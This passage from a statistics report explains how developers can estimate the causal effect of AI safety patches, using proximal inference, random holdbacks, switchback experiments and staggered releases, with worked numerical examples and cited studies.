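Suppose that in the hidden-attack example this second product has 4 violations per 10,000 on ordinary days and 12 when the attack is circulating. It would then average 9.1 on days when the main product had the patch and 4.8 on days when it did not. The patch cannot have caused this 4.3 gap, so the developer would know something else differed between patched and unpatched days. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because the second product might not share the hidden cause, or its violations might be too rare to show a difference.

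Researchers can also check for unmeasured confounding with a negative control exposure, which cannot affect the outcome but shares its hidden causes. Studies of air pollution use future pollution, since next week's air cannot make anyone ill this week. If future pollution still predicts illness after adjustment, the analysis has missed something. Shi and colleagues point out that this check requires the outcome not to influence later exposure. Air pollution studies meet that requirement because hospital admissions do not change the air. But this week's violations change next week's patches, so future patches would be associated with current violations even if there were no hidden cause.

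### Proximal inference

The gap of 4.3 in the second product shows that the comparison is biased but not by how much, because the attack may add more violations in one product than in the other. Proximal inference solves this with a second proxy, meaning another recorded variable that reflects the hidden cause. Let the second proxy be user reports, which are numerous on 60% of days with the attack and 10% of days without it. The reports do not cause violations, and for simplicity they do not influence patching either. The same 1,000 days then look like this:

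| Patch | User reports | Days | Violations, main product | Violations, second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Many | 158 | 23.23 | 11.29 |
| On | Few | 222 | 13.65 | 7.46 |
| Off | Many | 92 | 17.83 | 7.13 |
| Off | Few | 528 | 10.91 | 4.36 |

Adjusting for user reports in the ordinary way still gives the wrong sign, +3.4, because the reports are an imperfect record of the attack. But the reports let the developer compare the attack's effect on the two products. Among patched days, those with many reports have 9.58 more violations in the main product and 3.83 more in the second. Among unpatched days, the differences are 6.92 and 2.77. The ratio is 2.5 both times, so the attack adds 2.5 violations in the main product for every one in the second. The gap of 4.28 in the second product therefore corresponds to a bias of $4.28 \times 2.5 = 10.7$ in the main product, and subtracting this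 from 5.7 gives the true effect of −5.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues generalise this calculation in what they call the proximal g-formula. Let $Z$ be the proxy on the treatment side (here user reports) and $W$ the proxy on the outcome side (here the second product's violations). The analyst looks for a "bridge function" $h$ that satisfies the left-hand equation, then uses it in the right-hand one:

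$$E[Y \mid a, z] = \sum_w h(a,w)\,P(w \mid a,z), \qquad E[Y^a] = \sum_w h(a,w)\,P(w)$$

In the example, $h(a,w) = 2.5w - 5a$. The second product averages 6.4 violations over all days, so the main product would average 16 without the patch and 11 with it. When every relationship is linear, two ordinary regressions are enough. The first predicts $W$ from the patch and $Z$, and the second regresses violations on the patch and the predicted $W$. Using the actual $W$ in the second regression generally leaves some bias.

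The method replaces the assumption that the log contains every confounder with assumptions about the proxies. $Z$ must have no direct effect on the outcome, and neither the treatment nor $Z$ may affect $W$. The proxies must also vary enough to reflect the hidden cause, a condition called completeness. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause, so a proxy that records only "many" or "few" reports cannot distinguish between no attack, a weak attack and a strong one. If the reports barely changed during an attack, the ratio's denominator would be close to zero and the estimate would be unstable. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues concede that the data cannot confirm these assumptions, but think they are easier to judge from knowledge of the subject.

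*Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (Ying, Miao and Shi, 2021) develops doubly robust estimators for treatments that change over time. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) extends the approach to treatment rules that depend on a patient's condition. Both methods rely on data from many people.

### Texting and mood in one patient

Cui and colleagues adapted proximal inference to a single person. They use the person's outcome a few days earlier as the proxy $W$ and the treatment a few days later as the proxy $Z$, so the study needs no extra variables.

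They applied this to one participant in the smartphone study of bipolar disorder that Cai and colleagues had analysed. The treatment was texting at least one close contact that day, and the outcome was a negative mood score from 0 (best) to 32 (worst). Sleep, medication or therapy could plausibly affect both, and the analysis had no record of them. The estimates cover an 81-day window:

| Method | Effect of texting on negative mood | 95% confidence interval |
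|---|---|---|
| Regression without earlier days | −3.90 | −5.48 to −2.31 |
| Regression with the previous day | −1.46 | −2.35 to −0.56 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | −3.67 | −5.32 to −2.02 |
| Proximal, proxies two days away | 0.24 | −3.39 to 3.86 |
| Proximal, proxies three days away | 0.17 | −7.63 to 7.96 |

The apparent benefit of texting disappears in the proximal estimates, but their intervals are too wide to show that texting does nothing. Both intervals include an improvement of 3 points. Adjusting for the previous day's records already removed more than half of the effect in the simplest regression, so hidden causes need not account for the whole difference.

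Cui and colleagues chose this window because Cai and colleagues had found a significant effect there. An effect that stands out in one part of a 708-day record is likely to be partly luck, as is an unusually bad week that prompts a developer to patch a model. Choosing the window this way may have inflated the conventional estimates, but it cannot by itself explain why two methods disagree on the same 81 days.

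### When past violations drive patching

Cui and colleagues use past outcomes and future treatments as proxies. These are convenient because every time series contains them, but they are poorly suited to adaptive patching. Past outcomes are valid proxies only if they do not influence treatment, and a developer who patches in response to a bad week breaks this condition. Future treatments also fail as proxies, because today's violations help determine later patches.

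Cui and colleagues simulated this problem. Each simulated series had 90 time points and a true effect of −2, and they ran each setting 1,000 times. The table compares series in which past outcomes did not drive treatment with series in which they did. The proxy gap is the number of time points between the proxies and the treatment being studied, and the history is the number of earlier time points that the analysis adjusted for. Brackets give the average 95% confidence interval, and the last column refers to the series with feedback:

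| Proxy gap | History | Without feedback | With feedback | Intervals containing −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.95 (−21.4 to 17.5) | −2.55 (−13.9 to 8.8) | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 | −1.91 (−8.0 to 4.2) | −1.29 (−4.7 to 2.1) | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2 | −1.92 (−10.3 to 6.5) | −1.85 (−14.0 to 10.3) | 99.6% |
| 4 | 1 | −1.88 (−7.1 to 3.6) | −1.37 (−4.1 to 1.4) | 63.7% |
| 4 | 2 | −1.91 (−7.1 to 3.3) | −1.49 (−6.3 to 3.4) | 85.0% |
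| 4 | 3 | −1.92 (−12.9 to 9.1) | −1.71 (−13.5 to 10.1) | 99.6% |

Without feedback, the estimates are close to the true effect on average, and at least 99% of the intervals contain it. But the average interval in every case includes zero and large effects in both directions, so a developer with three months of daily data usually couldn't tell whether the patch helped, even if all the assumptions held. Ordinary regression with one earlier day did better in these series. Its average estimate was −1.95, with an average interval from −2.25 to −1.64, and its intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time.

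With feedback, adjusting for more history brought the average estimate closer to −2. At a gap of three, adjusting for a second day of history moved it from −1.29 to −1.85 and raised coverage, the share of intervals containing the truth, from 73.0% to 99.6%. But the average interval also became about three and a half times as wide, which probably explains much of the better coverage. Ordinary regression with one earlier day gave −1.62, and its much narrower intervals contained the truth only 35% of the time.

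A longer series does not solve the problem. With 10,000 time points (more than 27 years of daily data), coverage under feedback was between 10.3% and 63.7% in five of the six settings. In the sixth it was 98.9%, but the average interval ran from −31.7 to 27.4.

These results also weaken the reanalysis of texting. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a bad mood may affect whether someone texts the next day. They call this a mild violation and chose their two settings because these performed well in the simulations with feedback. At 90 time points, the intervals from both settings contained the true value more than 99% of the time, but they were more than 20 points wide. At 10,000 time points, the intervals contained the true value 10.3% of the time for one setting and 48.4% for the other.

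A developer could avoid these proxies by treating the past violations that staff saw as ordinary recorded confounders and looking elsewhere for variables that reflect hidden attacks. Violations in a second product are a candidate for $W$, especially if the developer grades those conversations only after the trial, so that the scores can't have influenced decisions to patch. This proxy would still fail if complaints about the same violations reached staff and led them to patch.

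## Which rollout designs need fewer assumptions?

A hidden attack cannot systematically bias the estimate of a patch's effect if chance alone decides who gets the patch or when they get it. A developer can bring chance into a rollout in several ways:

| Design | What it measures | Assumption it removes | Assumption it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdback of users | The live effect, from patched and unpatched users in the same weeks | The log contains every reason for patching, and conditions stay the same | Patched and unpatched users do not affect each other |
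| Random timing of one release | Whether the patch had any effect on the service | The reasons for choosing the date are unrelated to violations | To estimate the effect's size, the analyst must know what would have happened without the patch |
| Repeated on-off switching | The effect of leaving the patch on, averaged over the trial | Users do not affect each other, and conditions stay the same | Carryover ends within a known time |
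| Staggered patches across types of harm | The effect of each patch on its own type of harm | Nothing else changed across the whole service when the patch arrived | A patch for one harm does not change the others |

### A random holdback of users

The developer patches most accounts and leaves a random share on the old version until a date set in advance. A grader then scores conversations from both groups without knowing which version produced them. Because both groups use the service in the same weeks, news, trends and hidden attacks affect them equally on average.

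In a holdback, each group's prompts reflect its experience with its own version, so the comparison includes users' adaptation, which a paired comparison of saved versions leaves out. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that the two methods can rank models differently. In its invented example, 100 users of each of two models ask for a routine email. Both models give a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to try something harder next. On hard requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Over two rounds, the new model still has the lower success rate, 81% against 87%, because its users make more hard requests.

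The reverse effect could make a safety patch look more effective than it is. If the patch makes the model refuse more often and people with risky requests leave, the violation rate falls even if the remaining answers are no safer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found that refusals drive some users away. The study used the randomness in models' answers to compare what people did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Li recommends reporting the mix of prompts and the results for each type of task alongside the overall rate.

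A control group is especially valuable when people enter a study because of bad behaviour, since regression to the mean tends to improve their behaviour anyway. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a trial with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. After they consented, researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or to a control group. The trial measured six outcomes, including the share of toxic comments and whether moderators acted against a user in the following month. None differed significantly between the groups.

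### How many messages a holdback needs

Suppose the old version breaks the policy in 1% of relevant messages and the developer wants to detect a fall to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995\right]}{(0.01-0.005)^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

relevant messages. If 0.01% of messages are relevant, as in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, each group must send about 47 million messages in total. A service with a billion messages a day would collect enough for both groups in under three hours, although such a short trial could not show how users adapt.

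This calculation treats messages as independent. If each affected user sends five relevant messages and the correlation between one user's outcomes is 0.2, each group needs $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many messages, or about 84 million.

A small holdback leaves fewer people without the patch than an equal split does, but it takes longer. If only 5% of users keep the old version, the developer needs about 3,200 relevant messages from them and 61,000 from everyone else. Collecting these takes about 640 million messages in total, compared with 94 million for two equal groups.

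### Random timing

When a patch must reach everyone at once, the developer can still choose the release date at random. Suppose the developer records violations for 40 weeks and draws the release week from the 20 weeks between week 11 and week 30, inclusive. The draw does not depend on recent violation counts, so a bad week does not make a release the following week more likely.

The analyst then calculates the before-and-after change for the real date and for each of the other 19 dates. If the patch did nothing, the real date has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest fall. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that such tests are exact even with a single treated unit.

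The test does not reliably estimate the effect's size, because an unrecorded trend can still make a useless patch look effective. If the patch does nothing and violations are falling by 1 per 100,000 every week, the before-and-after fall is 20 per 100,000 for every candidate week. The real date then looks no different from the others, but the estimated effect is 20 per 100,000 when it should be zero.

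The test also has little power, because with 20 candidate dates its result is significant at the 5% level only if the real date shows the largest fall. Few safety patches can wait up to 20 weeks. A developer could use 20 candidate days instead, but the patch's effect would have to appear quickly.

### Repeated on-off switching

If a patch can be switched on and off, the developer can randomise it many times instead of once. Technology companies call this a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) derives a schedule that minimises the worst-case error when carryover lasts at most $m$ periods. Under this schedule, the developer tosses a fair coin every $m$ periods, except that the first and last stretches are twice as long. In a 60-day trial of a filter with two days of carryover, the tosses fall on days 1 and 5, then every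 two days until day 57.

A day provides evidence about leaving the filter on only if the filter was also on for the previous $m$ days. The estimate weights each such day by the probability of that run:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{on from } t-m \text{ to } t\}}{P(\text{on from } t-m \text{ to } t)} - \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{off from } t-m \text{ to } t\}}{P(\text{off from } t-m \text{ to } t)}\right)$$

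This estimate is unbiased without any model of how violations arise, even if conditions drift throughout the trial. It does depend on $m$, and overestimating carryover is safer than underestimating it. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a 120-period trial with two periods of carryover and a total effect of 3. Assuming only one period of carryover gave estimates that averaged 2. Assuming three periods gave the right average but raised the variance from 8.0 to 11.9.

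Even with the correct $m$, the standard error in that simulation was 2.8, almost as large as the effect. The formula is noisy because it multiplies the whole violation rate by the weights, including the part that the patch cannot change. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) suggests subtracting from each outcome a forecast made before the coin toss. In a 60-day trial with daily tosses, no carryover and about 50 violations per 100,000, the standard error would be about 13 if the filter had no effect. Subtracting a forecast with a typical error of 10 would reduce it to about 2.6.

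Past experiments can also help a company choose a schedule. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) compared candidate schedules on a ride-sharing platform's historical data. The best one used intervals of random length, on average twice as long as the company's usual ones, and cut the mean squared error by 33%.

### Randomisation inference for one series

The test for a random release date extends to any random schedule:

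1. Suppose the patch had no effect in any period, which statisticians call the sharp null hypothesis. Every day's violation rate would then have been the same under any schedule.
2. Draw a new schedule with the same coin-tossing procedure that produced the real one.
3. Recalculate the estimate from the new schedule and the recorded violation rates.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of schedules that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

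For example, a developer might toss a coin for each of eight pairs of days to decide which day gets the filter, which gives 256 possible schedules. If the filtered day had fewer violations in every pair, only the real schedule produces so large a fall, and the one-sided p-value is 1/256, or 0.4%. This result is valid even if days are correlated or conditions drift, because the p-value relies only on the randomness of the coin tosses. Piccininni and colleagues instead assume stationarity so that they don't need randomisation.

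Bojinov and Shephard applied the test to real trading data from AHL Partners, a London hedge fund. In 2016 the fund randomly sent orders for stock-index futures either to human traders or to an algorithm, labelled methods A and B without revealing which was which. The outcome was slippage, a measure of trading costs based on the price at which an order is filled. Over 2,271 orders in ten markets, method B raised slippage by an estimated 1.11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a p-value of 0.010. Two markets showed a significant difference individually, both in favour of method A. The analysis needed no model of market prices, which is notoriously hard to build. But a developer who switches a filter once a week would make only 52 random choices in a year, far fewer than the fund's 2,271.

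Rejecting the sharp null shows only that the patch changed something at some time. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) reports that Jerzy Neyman called the sharp null "uninteresting and academic" in 1935. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017) shows that if a one-sided test finds a fall in violations, it also rules out the possibility that the patch never reduced violations, even if any harm it did varied between periods. An analyst can also get an exact confidence interval by testing a range of possible effects, but the usual justification requires the effect to be the same in every period.

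Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, estimate long-lasting effects from rapid switching. They assume that

$$y_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} g_s\,x_{t-s} + e_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the patch is on and 0 if it is off, $g_s$ is the patch's effect $s$ days later, and $e_t$ is the violation rate without the patch. The background rate $e_t$ can drift in any way, provided that the patch does not affect it. Random daily switching reveals each $g_s$, and their sum is the effect of leaving the patch on. In the earlier example where bad days tended to follow bad days, the filter's average effects are −0.30 on the same day, −0.12 on the next and −0.048 on the day after. Continued indefinitely, they add up to the long-run effect of −0.50.

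The model assumes that the patch has the same effect each time and that effects add up. A filter that blocks a fifth of violations doesn't meet these assumptions, because it prevents 10 violations in a week that would have had 50, but 50 in a week that would have had 250. Analysing the logarithm of the rate might help.

In a simulated 35-day comparison of two drugs, Liang and Recht found that daily random switching was slightly more precise than designs with five-day gaps. The average estimate of the immediate effect was 1.03 times its standard deviation with daily switching and 0.83 times with gaps. Both ratios are too low for reliable detection, so a developer would need a much longer trial to detect an effect of that relative size.

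### Checking results while the trial runs

Developers will want to check the results every day, particularly if the patch might be harmful, but repeated checks can make an ordinary test unreliable. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* reports a simulation of 1,000 trials of a treatment with no effect, with ten measurements in each treatment block and a t-test after every block. By the sixth block, about 60% of the trials had produced a false positive. Repeated testing of independent data would give a much lower figure, so the t-test was probably also treating correlated measurements as independent.

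The paper's confidence sequence is centred on the average of the weighted estimates from the blocks so far. After $k$ blocks, it extends in each direction by

$$w_k = \frac{\sqrt{(S_k + c)\,\ln\frac{S_k + c}{c\,\alpha^2}}}{k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the sum of the blocks' estimated variances, $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% sequence and $c$ is a positive constant that the analyst chooses in advance. In simulations with a real effect, the intervals contained the true effect at every check in 95.9% to 100% of trials. They first excluded zero after 31 to 33 blocks on average.

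The interval lets the developer stop at any time, but even with the best choice of $c$ for a given moment, it is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one. The developer therefore needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. The theory also requires a random choice in every block, so it does not cover a schedule fixed in advance.

### Staggering patches across types of harm

A developer cannot easily switch a weight patch on and off. Teachers have a similar problem, because pupils cannot unlearn a skill. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) explains that psychologists and educators therefore often use designs in which the treatment starts once and stays. A multiple-baseline design strengthens this approach by starting the treatment at different times for different behaviours.

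Suppose a developer has patches for malware, medical misinformation, harassment, fraud and self-harm. It measures all five violation rates for several weeks, puts the patches in random order and releases one every three weeks. If each rate falls only after its own patch is released, a change in the news or in the whole user base is unlikely to be the cause, because it would usually affect several rates at once.

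The analyst can test the result by comparing the real order with every other possible order. Five types of harm give 120 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.8%. It is 4.2% with four types and 17% with three, so reaching the 5% level takes at least four types. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of the patches worked, and the average effect applies to this particular set of patches.

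The design works poorly if a patch for one harm also reduces others. If training against malware also makes the model more cautious about fraud, the fraud rate will fall before the fraud patch arrives, and the analyst will underestimate that patch's effect. OpenAI's October 2025 update targeted two categories on the same day, and staggered dates would have provided stronger evidence.

### When users affect each other

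Attackers can distort a holdback by moving between the groups. Suppose each group has 100,000 conversations and would have 50 violations without the patch. The patch stops 20 violations in the patched group, but those attackers try again from second accounts in the unpatched group and succeed. The patched group then has 30 violations and the unpatched group has 70, a difference of 40, although patching everyone would prevent only 20 per 100,000 conversations.

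A patch's effect can also depend on how many users have it. When only 5% do, attackers have little reason to look for a way round it, so the effect may shrink after full release. A developer can check for such problems by changing the share of patched users at random times. If the violation rate among unpatched users changes with that share, the groups are affecting each other.

Ride-hailing companies have a similar problem when they test new prices, because drivers with the new prices change the work available to the others. Bojinov and colleagues explain that companies often change prices for a whole city at once and treat the city as a single unit. An AI developer could do the same with its whole service, or with language communities that rarely share attacks. This largely solves interference, but leaves far fewer units than a trial that randomises users.

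*Sequential causal inference in a single world of connected units* (Bibaut, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) keeps individuals as units and extends the g-formula to cases where one person's outcome may depend on other people's past treatments and outcomes. The method assumes that the same rule produces outcomes from the recorded past for every person at every time. Under this assumption, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of periods, even though the whole network is a single connected history. The method also covers adaptive treatment and early stopping.

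The record must include the connections through which one user can affect another. In a disease example, Bibaut and colleagues include the people each person has recently met. A developer rarely knows which users read the same jailbreak forum, so switching the whole service seems more practical for patches against organised attacks. For patches that help people in distress, who have less reason to coordinate, an ordinary holdback is probably good enough.

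### Withholding a safety patch

The obvious objection to a holdback is that it leaves some people, usually without their agreement, with a version the developer believes is more dangerous, and some harms are irreversible. Kireyev points out that a trial of refusals requires the model to comply with risky requests it would otherwise refuse.

But developers can be wrong about what will help. The Camden programme for frequent hospital patients looked successful until researchers compared it with a control group. A patch may also do harm, for example by making the model refuse people who need help. Withholding the patch may cause few extra violations. In the sample-size example with equal groups, the unpatched group would receive about 47 non-compliant answers instead of 24, though 23 more bad answers to people in a mental health crisis could still be serious. A trial also has to measure the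 right outcome, which OpenAI failed to do in its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) describes health trials that randomise each person many times. In one, called BariFit, people who had had weight-loss surgery had a 50% chance each morning for 112 days of receiving a reminder to record their food. Such trials do not randomise when treatment would be unsafe, such as when a phone notification would reach someone who is driving, so their results apply only to the remaining moments. An AI developer could make a similar compromise by always applying a filter to clearly dangerous conversations and randomising its use only in borderline ones.

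The developer can also randomise the order of a gradual release. If a rollout will take ten days anyway, assigning users to those days at random adds no delay and leaves a random unpatched group for the first nine. Comparing the two groups shows only the patch's early effect, because everyone has it by the tenth day.

When a comparison of saved versions has already shown that a patch fixes a severe failure, it has removed most of the doubt, so a long holdback is hard to justify and random order is a better choice. When the benefit is uncertain or the patch may cause many needless refusals, a short holdback with a rule for stopping early seems more responsible than an immediate release to everyone.

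### What to record at each patch decision

None of these designs works without an accurate record of what the developer did. Even when a developer cannot randomise, the same record makes a later g-formula analysis more credible. Staff should complete each entry before they see the results:

| What to record | Invented example | How the analyst uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Information seen | Alarm at 62 per 100,000, three user reports, a news article about a jailbreak | To adjust for the reasons behind the decision |
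| Options considered | Keep the filter as it is, make it stricter, or change the system prompt | To see which treatments the data can compare |
| Probability of each option | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with the random number drawn | To weight the outcomes and rerun the random draw |
| Exact versions | Weights, system prompt, filter, router and sampling settings, with the time each change reached users | To identify the treatment and rebuild it later |
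| Grader | Model version, instructions and error rates on examples labelled by people | To separate a change in behaviour from a change in measurement |

The probabilities are exact only if a random number generator makes the final choice. If a manager writes down 0.8 and then decides by judgement, that number is a guess. If a fixed rule determines the choice, the entry should give a probability of 1 so that the analyst can see that positivity fails. The probabilities may change during a trial as long as the log records when they change. For example, AHL Partners lowered the share of orders going to method B in three markets in July 2016, and Bojinov and Shephard could still analyse the whole year.

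Version names need the same care, because a product name can cover several models. Kireyev used two sources of conversations. In one, he could match at least 99.7% of the conversations in each group to a single dated version of the model, and confirm that nearly all used the same sampling settings. The other let users change how random the answers were but did not record their choices, so he could not rule out that they affected the results.

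Kireyev's two automated graders agreed on 89% of the answers that both judged. That much disagreement could easily hide a fall in a rate from 1% to 0.5%. Within its privacy rules, the developer should therefore keep a random sample of conversations from before and after every decision to regrade.
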